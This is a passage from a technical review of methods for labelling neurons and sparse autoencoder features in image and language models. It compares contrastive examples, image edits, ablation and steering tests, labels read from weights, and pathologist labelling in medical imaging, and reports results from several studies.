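To separate two properties that nearly always occur together, the labeller needs examples that have one and not the other.

A simple approach is to compare strongly activating examples with weakly activating ones. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) did this for the 64 neurons in one layer of a scene classifier. For each neuron, they used images that produced at least 80 percent of its maximum activation as positive examples and images that produced at most 20 percent as negative examples, and left out the rest.

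The images came with lists of the objects in them, which the researchers linked to a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia. A program then searched for a category, or a combination of two, that applied to the positive images and not to the negative ones. This search is called *concept induction*. It ranked candidates by coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{positives that fit the label} + \text{negatives that do not}}{\text{all positives and negatives}}$$

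One neuron had a maximum activation of 10.90, so its positive images had activations of at least 8.72 and its negative images at most 2.18. The program ranked "crosswalk" first, with a coverage of 99.4 percent.

Coverage, like simple accuracy, can be high for a wrong label if few images activate the neuron strongly. Every active neuron in the study got a label with more than 96 percent coverage, but later tests showed that some of these labels were wrong. Dalal and colleagues also don't compare their labels with labels from positive images alone, so it's unclear whether the negative images helped.

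Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, choose the negative images more carefully and do make that comparison. For each strongly activating image, they look for the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. If the strongest images show cats in cardboard boxes, the negative images should show cats without boxes. The researchers measure similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as comparable lists of numbers.

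The pairs have two uses. One is to show both sets to a language model that can process images and ask it for concepts present in the first set and absent from the second. For 200 autoencoder features with three labels each, this raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529. It also improved the correlation between the labels and the features' activations by up to 18 percent, for all but one of the labelling models.

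The other use is to choose a label from a fixed vocabulary. Let $\phi(x^+)$ be CLIP's list of numbers for a strongly activating image and $\phi(x^-)$ the list for its contrasting image, both scaled to length 1. The method subtracts what the two share:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma \,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle \, \phi(x^-)$$

It then sums the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose list of numbers best matches the total. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much it subtracts.

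In a made-up example with two numbers, the first measures "box" and the second measures "cat". A cat in a box is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a cat alone is $(0, 1)$. Without subtraction, the best label is "cat", since 0.8 is larger than 0.6. With $\gamma = 1$, the result is $(0.6, 0)$ and the best label is "box".

Bouanani and colleagues compared methods on 200 units from each of two image networks and two autoencoders. They had an image generator make pictures from each label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the unit, as a percentage of its highest activation in the dataset. They also calculated the AUC against random photographs, and the correlation between the unit's activations on held-out photographs and an automatic estimate of how well each photograph fits the label. They extended SemanticLens, which uses only strongly activating images.

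| Method | Activation on generated images | AUC | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 36% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 41% | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Linear Explanations | 37% | 0.87 | 0.28 |

None of these tests reuses the labelling images. The contrasting images clearly improved scores on the test with generated pictures, and for one of the networks the score rose steadily with $\gamma$, which suggests that the subtraction itself was responsible. But the correlation hardly changed, and Linear Explanations did best on that measure, as it had in the crowd-worker study by Oikarinen and colleagues, probably because it uses the whole range of activations. So contrasting images help to identify what activates a unit strongly, but do little to explain its weaker activations.

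The images that most strongly activated one feature nearly all showed spiders, and methods without contrasting images labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The contrasting images showed spiders and insects without webs, and the new method chose "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly. But the subtraction can remove too much. For an elephant feature, the contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of what made the feature about an animal, so the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it chose "African elephant".

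The same thing happened with a model that detects skin cancer, where the contrasting images were nearly identical to the strongly activating ones. When the labels came from a list of eight diagnoses, full subtraction gave a correlation of 0.12, worse than SemanticLens's 0.18. Half subtraction, combined with labels that a language model wrote from both sets of images, gave 0.25, the best result of any method. In one case the other methods gave a label that described the photograph as a magnified close-up, although the contrasting images were close-ups too. The new method gave "longitudinal nail streaks". Another model scored these labels, and no dermatologist judged them.

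The number of images also matters. For one network, increasing it from 30 to 100 per unit lowered SemanticLens's score on generated pictures by 14 percent, but the contrastive method's by only 4 percent. The contrastive method gives less weight to images that activate the unit less strongly, which seems to reduce the harm they do.

### Images edited to raise or lower a feature

Contrasting images have to exist in the dataset. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, try to get around this by making the missing image. They encode a photograph, change one autoencoder feature, and use a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. For each image position where the feature is prominent, the change is

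$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z\, w$$

where $h$ is the network's list of activations, $z$ is the feature's activation and $w$ is its direction. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. One feature's strongest photographs left it unclear whether it concerned pale tails, the tail's position or flight. Strengthening it turned the tail whiter.

The November 2026 benchmark tests whether such pictures help someone predict a feature's activation. It covers four photograph collections and two image networks, with 1,000 features for each of the eight combinations. Each feature has five pairs of new photographs that the network represents similarly but that differ greatly in how strongly they activate the feature. This makes the task harder than in the earlier experiments, where people chose between two unrelated photographs. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra used the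 evidence to predict which photograph in each pair had the higher activation, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Evidence | Birds | Cars | Everyday objects | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label written from top examples | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top examples and edited images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
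| Top and bottom examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| Top, bottom and edited | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

(The first three columns of figures are for the image network DINOv3.)

Adding bottom examples, the photographs that activate the feature least, raised accuracy in all eight combinations, by 5 percentage points on average. Edited images added about 1 point. In a collection that contains only birds, any bottom example rules out "bird" as the answer, even though it wasn't chosen to resemble the top examples. This may be why bottom examples helped less with everyday objects, where the top examples already differ from most other photographs.

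Most rows of the table concern the examples themselves rather than labels written from them. In a smaller test on 200 bird features, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a one-sentence label from each kind of evidence, then made its predictions from that sentence alone. Accuracy was 62.9 percent with labels from top examples, 64.7 percent with labels from top examples and edited images, 67.3 percent with labels from top and bottom examples, and 67.1 percent with labels from all three. The test used 1,000 pairs, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. The results support adding bottom examples but give no reason to add edited images as well.

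The edits are unreliable. When Gu and colleagues ran the edited pictures back through the network, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64 percent of the time, so more accurate editing might help more. Edits that work could distinguish properties that always occur together in the data, which bottom examples can't do.

### Trying to refute a label

All these methods change the evidence before the labeller writes anything. Another option is to treat the label as a guess and look for examples that prove it wrong.

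Dalal and colleagues did this after concept induction. They searched Google Images for each label, ran the results through the classifier and kept a label only if at least 80 percent of the new images activated its neuron. The labels "dishcloth, toaster" and "plank, casserole" had coverage above 99 percent, but only 16 and 4 percent of the new images, respectively, activated their neurons. Twenty labels passed. Using images they had held back, the researchers then compared activations on each label's images with activations on the other labels' images. The difference was statistically significant for every label except "building".

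Passing this test is limited evidence for a label, because a neuron may respond almost as often to images found with other labels. The neuron labelled "central reservation" responded to 96 percent of images found with that label and 85 percent of images found with other labels. The threshold the researchers used is also unclear. The paper gives it as 80 percent of the neuron's maximum activation, which is 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron, and reports that 43 of 47 held-back crosswalk images reached that level. But it also gives the median activation of those 47 images as 4.13, which is impossible if 43 of them reached 8.72. The figures would make sense if the researchers had counted every image that activated the neuron at all.

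Searching for images that match a label can show that the label is too broad, but the search may return images too typical to reveal this. For text, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) uses harder cases, which are sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and revises the label over several rounds. Such sentences can refute a label that is too broad, like "pets" for a feature that activates only on dogs. The final label still needs to be tested on sentences that weren't used to revise it.

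### Changes with measured support

Showing the labeller examples that don't activate the unit has the best support, because it improved written labels on new images in two separate studies. It also takes little extra computation, since the researcher has already computed the activations. Non-activating examples that closely resemble the activating ones should be more informative than random ones, but the skin-cancer results are a reason to check that the two sets aren't almost identical.

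This may not work as well for text. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Paulo and colleagues found that, for language models, adding non-activating passages increased the labels' sensitivity but reduced their specificity.

Sampling more widely and writing several labels is a sensible precaution for neurons, because they often have more than one meaning. The measured benefit depends on knowing which of the labels is good, so each label needs its own test. For autoencoder features, PRISM's results give little reason to write five labels instead of one. With any method, a project should relabel a sample of its units using text from a second corpus, because the choice of text can change the scores more than the choice of labelling model.

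## Intervention studies: does the label describe what the unit does to the output?

Most scores for a label are based only on the unit's activation, so a label can score well without describing how the unit affects the output. To measure that effect, a researcher has to change the activation, run the rest of the network and compare the new output with the original.

### Ablation and steering

Suppose $h$ is the list of numbers that a layer passes on, $a$ is a unit's activation, and $d$ is the direction in which the unit changes $h$. For an autoencoder feature, $d$ is its column of the decoder matrix. A neuron in a language model works in a similar way, since it adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers, as Shone and Dunlap point out. The two main interventions are

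$$\text{ablation: } h' = h - a\,d \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } h' = h + c\,d$$

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting the unit to zero or, in some studies, to its average value. Setting it to zero changes nothing on inputs where the unit is already inactive. Steering adds the unit's direction in an amount $c$ that the researcher chooses, and it works on any input. A large $c$ can push the network into states that never occur naturally, so the effects of steering may differ from what the unit normally does. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen for the purpose steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but this doesn't establish that the same neurons cause the behaviour without steering.

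Both interventions can test a label, as long as the label implies something about the output. If the label "Arabic script" is right, ablating the feature should make Arabic tokens less likely, as it did for the feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. The test also needs a control, such as ablating another unit with a similar-sized contribution, because any change of that size might disturb the output.

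The measured effect of an intervention also depends on what is measured. A language model gives each token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of "John". Ablating the feature lowers a 60 percent probability of "John" to 17 percent, but lowers a 99.9 percent probability only to 99.3 percent. Someone who checked only whether the model's answer changed would conclude that the feature does nothing in the second case.

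### Units that make more sense from their outputs

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reports that the descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. One of them describes the neuron that raises the probability of "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. But a metric that compares a description with the neuron's activations can't penalise the description for leaving out the neuron's effect on "John".

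Shone and Dunlap report that this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output weights. Anyone who read those weights without checking the activation's sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron makes "John" less likely.

In a similar case on Neuronpedia, a feature's label described a mixture, and only the tokens that the feature promotes showed that its subject was cities. In both examples, the inputs look unrelated but the output is simple.

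A label can also describe a feature's inputs accurately but miss its main function. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires on "on" and on certain verbs, and mainly helps the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". The label "the word 'on'" would do fairly well in a test on inputs, but it wouldn't explain why the model has this feature. Cammarata gives another example, a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

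Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute different concepts at different times, because its positive and negative activations add opposite vectors. If each sign contributes a different concept, the neuron needs two labels.

Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds with the *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into tokens. The lens relies on an average, over many positions in text, of how sensitive later values are to earlier ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy values at some positions corrupt this average, and they offer an improved version. Because readouts of a neuron's output can be wrong too, there is reason to confirm them by intervention, as Shone and Dunlap did by switching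 neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

These examples show that the problem occurs, but people picked them because they are striking, so they don't show how common it is. Even so, it takes little effort to show the labeller the few tokens after the peak, as Gerstner and Schütze do, or the tokens that the unit promotes.

### Removing labelled units from image classifiers

In an early and influential ablation study, Bau and colleagues (2020) removed four units from a scene classifier, which then became much worse at recognising ski resorts. They first picked the units that mattered most for ski resorts and only then looked at their labels, such as "snow". The study therefore shows that some important units have sensible labels, but it doesn't test whether a sensible label means that a unit is important. Testing that would mean removing every unit labelled "snow" and checking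 whether the classifier gets worse at snowy scenes in particular.

In the aircraft study, Sharma started from the labels and picked eight features with clear visual patterns, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma used only the 50 image patches that activated it most. In one set of tests, Sharma blurred part of the photograph. In another, Sharma left the photograph unchanged and set the feature to zero inside the network.

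| Change | Average drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch that activated the feature | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the activating patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Zero the feature at that patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero the feature across the whole image | 0.098 | 0% |
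| Zero a random feature across the whole image | 0.000 | 0% |

(The figures for zeroing leave out the error that comes from passing the activations through the autoencoder.)

The landing-gear feature is a typical case. Blurring the gear and its surroundings lowered the logit for the Boeing 737 by 4.3, but removing the feature everywhere lowered it by only 0.07. The classifier evidently uses that part of the photograph but hardly depends on this feature to do so. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several features and regions. The blurring results may also slightly overstate the features' importance, since the random patches used for comparison will sometimes show only sky.

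Testing each feature only on its own top examples gives no information about weaker activations, which may be far more numerous. It also can't distinguish between competing labels. All 50 of the landing-gear feature's top patches come from the Boeing 737, so the results would look the same whether the right label is "rear landing gear" or "the underside of a 737". Ablating the feature on photographs of other aircraft with their wheels down would help to separate the two. The test is also limited by its sample, because eight hand-picked features can't represent a dictionary of 8,192.

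A small effect doesn't refute a label's claim about inputs, and it may understate what the unit contributes. If three features carry the same evidence, removing one may change nothing because the other two remain. Something like this seems to happen when language models recall facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact. Removing all the units that share a label is therefore a fairer test of the concept than removing one, but it can't show whether the label fits each unit.

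### Why activations don't reveal the effect of an intervention

Researchers often select a feature because its activation rises and falls with some behaviour, then ablate or steer it to try to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that finding a feature that tracks a behaviour doesn't guarantee that ablating or steering it will change the behaviour.

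In a simple example, a network has two internal numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal on real data, and its output is $x_2$. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output.

Their general result extends this idea. On any set of prompts, the activations vary in some directions and stay constant in others. We can add a term that depends only on a constant direction to the function that turns activations into outputs, without changing the output on any prompt. Every correlation and ranking then stays the same, but an intervention that moves the activations in that direction can now have any effect. Without further assumptions, evidence from natural prompts therefore can't determine even whether such an intervention will raise or lower an output.

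The theorem doesn't mention labels, but a label based on top examples rests on the same kind of evidence, so the limit applies to it too. Anyone with access to the network can get around this by measuring how sensitive the output is to the change. If $\Delta(h)$ is the change that the intervention makes and $F$ is the output, its approximate average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\right]$$

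where $\nabla F(h)$ is the list of sensitivities. Calculating this takes one backward pass through the network per prompt, the same operation that training uses.

Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from a *probe*, a simple regression of the output on the feature's activation. They used autoencoders for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks such as naming a country's capital or doing simple arithmetic. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the sensitivity estimate gave the correct direction of change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe.

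The probe's figures understate its performance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and because the probe read only the last token of each prompt, where many of the features never fired. For GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect that the probe missed entirely for this sort of reason. Even allowing for that, the probe seems to have been no better than chance.

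A feature's rank can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the correct answer less likely, even though ablating it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but their broader comparison supports the same conclusion. In every combination of model and task, sets of features selected by sensitivity had larger effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation.

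The estimate works best for small changes. When the researchers steered a feature at five times its highest observed activation, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half its size in most cases. Claims about strong steering need a direct test at that strength.

### Labels that come from the weights

Another approach is to work out what a feature does from the network's weights, without any examples. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as having two directions. One is the direction $e$ that the encoder responds to, and the other is the direction $d$ that the decoder adds. If $W_E$ has one row for each token entering the model and $W_U$ has one row for each token it can produce, then

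$$\text{input scores} = W_E\,e \qquad\qquad \text{output scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(d)$$

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before it produces its output. Tokens with high input scores should activate the feature, and the feature should promote tokens with high output scores. One feature in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B has output tokens such as "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", which almost amount to a label already.

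Most features are less clear. Liu and Deng counted a feature as clear if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores strongly favoured a few tokens. By this standard, about 24 percent of features in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 26 percent in the larger one had a clear output. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which the researchers set at the median of one layer. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama-3.1-8B, hardly any features in the first layers had clear output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Clear input tokens were very common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the network.

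This suggests that labels need to describe different things at different depths. In Llama's early layers, a label that names the activating tokens may capture most of what matters about a feature. In its last layers, a feature's effect on the output is often easiest to name, and a label that describes only the input leaves it out. A feature with no clear tokens in its input or output may still do something useful, such as direct the model's attention to certain words.

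Liu and Deng checked the output scores by ablating 100 clear features per layer. For each one, they used the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of its top output token. They compared this with the change from ablating an unclear feature that made a contribution of similar size at the same position. The clear feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for clear features and 0.02 to 0.13 for unclear ones. A large part of this difference is built into the test, because the researchers chose the token that the clear feature points towards. The ablation does provide evidence that later layers don't cancel the effect. The test used only each feature's strongest prompt, so it doesn't cover weak activations.

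Golimblevskaia and colleagues produce written labels from weights. They work with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a whole layer of neurons computes. Their method finds tokens with unusually high input scores and adds tokens linked to the feature through earlier features. It then runs these tokens through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. It can also add the tokens that the feature promotes.

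The method found at least one confirmed token for 59 percent of features in GPT-2, 33 percent in a Gemma model and 25 percent in a Llama model. Its labels were generally at least as good as labels from top examples for producing new text that activates the feature. They had lower purity, a score that drops when a feature also fires strongly on text that doesn't fit the label. This is probably because many features depend on context that a list of tokens can't express. Where the weights gave no label, labels from examples tended to be poor too.

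The study also measured the effect of interventions, using the fourth score from Puri and colleagues' FADE framework. They call this score faithfulness, in a narrower sense than usual, and it measures how strongly changing a feature moves the model's output towards what the label describes. It was low for every kind of label, including those that listed output tokens, and rose somewhat in later layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since a transcoder feature supplies only a small part of what the model passes on. A low score could mean that the label is wrong about the output or that the feature has little effect on anything, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

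Weights can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that two components can have a strong connection in the weights even though they are never active together on real text. This happens because a model fits many components into a limited number of dimensions, which creates accidental overlaps. The same researchers had earlier seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused across millions of tokens. A label read from weights therefore needs to be checked on real text.

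### Do the strongest activations matter most?

If weak activations hardly affect the output, a label based on strong ones may be good enough. The best evidence that weak activations have little effect comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, whose layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the 7.8 percent of neurons in the chosen experts that had the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

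They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This is much stronger evidence for studying strong activations than how the examples look, because it comes from changing the network and measuring the result. It also partly addresses the worry about the invented unit that fires strongly on one topic and weakly on a more common one, since the weak activations of many neurons may not matter much.

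But "strong" covers many more activations here than in ordinary labelling. If a neuron's expert receives a million tokens, 30,000 of the neuron's activations lie above the 97th percentile and another 30,000 lie below the 3rd. A list of the 20 strongest contains one in 1,500 of the activations at the positive end and none at the negative end. The result supports taking examples from across both ranges much more than it supports reading only the top 20.

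Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could possibly repair.
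- The agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the detection test easy because it rarely includes near misses. High accuracy can also hide many errors when a neuron seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are wrong for 5 percent of the passages that activate it and 5 percent of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the predictions would correctly identify 95 that activate the neuron and wrongly include 4,995 that don't.

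The repair test is more convincing because it counts errors only to the extent that they affect the model's predictions. But it still tests whether the description predicts when the neuron fires. A description could repair most of the damage without mentioning what the neuron promotes, because the neuron's own output weights produce that effect.

### One main job?

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into *modes* according to which earlier parts of the network cause them and how later parts use them. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. But the researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. Small samples tend to miss such modes. Average loss is a poor guide to their importance, because a mode that is rare in ordinary text adds little to the average, even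 if it is decisive in the few cases where it occurs. An investigator looking for the cause of unusual behaviour may care most about those cases.

Cammarata's essay, which came out a month earlier, reports a preliminary audit of another model, Qwen3-32B. The audit counts *poles*, where a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. A neuron can have two poles, so it may need two labels even if each pole has one main job.

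Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation is included. The Titanic neuron activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Whether these belong to the same function is a matter of judgement, but they matter to anyone who reads the label "Titanic" and expects the neuron not to activate on a story about a paddle steamer.

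Some apparently unrelated meanings may share a history. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also argues that a well-known piece of evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a mistake. An earlier study co-written by Cammarata had shown a car feature apparently spread over several dog neurons, but no later neuron reads that combination. These arguments use what happens before and after a neuron to interpret its inputs, so they do little to defend labelling from top examples alone.

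The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how well it carries over to others, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. The table gives the results for four families of dense models, which have no experts.

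| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. Larger models therefore rely on a smaller fraction of their neurons, which agrees with Goodfire's general picture, but the fraction is well above 7.8 percent. The total number needed still rose, which is a practical problem. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, nobody could explain one prediction by reading 286,000 labels, although most of those neurons probably matter very little to any particular question.

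Part of the gap arises because Goodfire's count left out the neurons in its model's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of these neurons. When inneratom-ai included them, the model was keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 percent.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models activated most strongly on only a few different tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm gave almost as much selectivity. If the tokens that reach a neuron are already similar, its top examples will look coherent whatever the neuron does. It's unclear whether this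 applies to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

None of these measurements tests the labels. They also don't answer testingthewaters's question about which texts Goodfire used, which matters because labels can change with the corpus. The 90 percent figure should be tested directly on other models and less ordinary text, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

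## Labelling by pathologists and other domain experts in practice

Labelling a feature that fires on one arrangement of gland cells takes a specialist, whereas almost anyone can label a dog feature from its strongest photographs. Much of the work with specialists comes from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from samples such as thin slices of stained tissue. Pathologists have precise names for patterns that a lay person couldn't tell apart, so their labels should be better. But their training also gives them firm expectations about which patterns matter. They also see very little of the data, since a scanned slide can hold ten billion pixels and they usually look at a few small squares, called tiles.

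### One pathologist and 100 features

In *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images* (2019), Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues had a pathologist interpret features that a computer had learned without anyone marking cancer on the slides. They used 100 slides of removed prostates, one per patient. Two autoencoders compressed small pieces of the slides, and a clustering algorithm sorted the pieces into 100 groups, each treated as a feature. The only medical information they used was whether the cancer had returned soon after surgery.

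Toyonori Tsuzuki, the paper's second author and a specialist in such cancers, then examined the images closest to the centre of each group. These typical images should represent the group better than prototypes, which are extreme members, but they still don't show how much the group varies.

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by *Gleason patterns*, which run from 3, where the glands are still separate and well formed, to 5, where they have largely broken down. The paper's main figure shows ten features linked to recurrence, and Tsuzuki recognised eight of them as pattern 4 or 5. The other two were bleeding and dense connective tissue without cancer cells. Of ten features linked to no recurrence, one was pattern 3, eight were loose connective tissue, and one was a cancer-free surgical margin. The connective tissue was surprising because pathologists don't normally assess it when grading prostate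 cancer.

Yamamoto and colleagues tested the features on 742 other patients. The features predicted recurrence within a year with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for Gleason scores from expert pathologists. The AUC here is the chance that a patient whose cancer returned gets a higher risk score than one whose cancer did not. At two other hospitals the figures were 0.85 and 0.72. This is good evidence that the features are informative about the disease, but it doesn't test the names Tsuzuki gave them. The predictions use only the features' numerical values, so they would be just as accurate if every name were wrong.

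The names also fit the outcomes closely, with dense tissue linked to recurrence and loose tissue to no recurrence. If Tsuzuki knew which group an image came from, that may have influenced the descriptions. A second pathologist who didn't know the outcomes could check this in an afternoon.

### Sparse autoencoder features of tissue and blood

More recent work applies sparse autoencoders to *pathology foundation models*, large image networks that learn from tissue images and can then be used for many tasks. In *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) named features by what they call manual examination of the images that activated them most. They don't say who examined the images, how many people did so or whether those people were blinded.

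*Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* checks feature labels against cell counts, which is better evidence than examining the strongest examples. It reports strong correlations between single features and the numbers of particular immune cells, such as plasma cells and lymphocytes. These correlations also cover images with few such cells or none, so they can expose a label that fits only the strongest examples. The study found no such features in a model trained on natural images, which suggests that they come from training on tissue. But a count can't separate properties that always occur together. Lymphocytes have small, dark nuclei, so a feature that responds to crowded dark dots would also correlate with their number.

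Zhao, Maliga and colleagues (2026) also draw on expert interpretation in *Compositional and interpretable representation of histology using AI foundation models*, and use the interpreted features to describe how different tissues are laid out on a slide. In haematology, Dasdelen, Lim and Buck (2025), in *CytoSAE*, trained an autoencoder on over 40,000 images of single blood cells. They also applied it to bone marrow cells and validated the concepts it found there with medical experts. Features are probably easier to label from images of single cells, because each image contains less that an expert could mistake for the cause of the activation.

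Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, use features to study how a slide would have to change for a classifier to change its prediction. Their autoencoder learned 12,288 features from 141 million tiles, and they represent each feature by its ten strongest tiles, or one tile in 14 million. The ranking doesn't limit how many of the ten can come from the same slide. The paper names fewer than ten features, such as "cytoplasmic vacuolization" (bubbles inside cells), and doesn't say who chose the names.

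In a blinded test, six board-certified pathologists judged edited images rather than feature labels. An image generator had altered images of tissue towards a target, for example from a virus-linked type of throat cancer to the type without the virus. Two pathologists judged each of the 30 cases. In 58 of the 60 judgements, they found the edited image closer to the target than the original was, and in 55 they found it more plausible than images from two other editing methods.

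These are strong results for the editing, but they say less about what any single feature means. Let $z$ be a tile's list of feature activations and $p$ the average list for the ten strongest tiles. The edit replaces $z$ with

$$z' = (1-s)\,z + s\,p$$

where $s$ sets the strength. This moves every feature that is active in the ten tiles, and not just the one that selected them. When Qin and colleagues changed only the selected feature, they often got visible artefacts or changes they hadn't intended. The pathologists' verdicts therefore support a description of the ten tiles taken together more than a label for the feature.

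Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) tested features more directly in *Histoscope*, which presents a tool for inspecting the features of colorectal tissue models. Two blinded pathologists judged that 82 percent of the panels for individual features showed a single thing. The tool had guessed which features were monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one thing, based on whether they fire selectively on one diagnostic class. *Histoscope* reports that the pathologists agreed about all 50 features that the tool had called monosemantic, but also saw a single pattern in 32 of the 38 that it had called polysemantic. They disagreed with the tool mostly because the same pattern occurs in several diagnoses.

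The tool's mistake is easy to make because medical datasets are usually labelled with diagnoses. The study gives good reason to ask experts about appearance instead. It is weaker evidence about names, for the same reason that the students' yes-or-no ratings of image units are.

### How often pathologists agree

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled images of real tissue and two kinds of synthetic image. Working independently, the pathologists picked a class for each image from a fixed list or marked it as uncertain. One kind of synthetic image maximises the network's score for a class. The other comes from an *activation atlas*, a map that groups similar activations, averages each group and shows an image adjusted to reproduce that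 average.

Neither kind of synthetic image is a prototype, and choosing from a list is easier than thinking of a name. The results are still a useful guide to how fine a distinction one expert's label can support.

Two raters sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers used measures that correct for this. *Fleiss' kappa* is

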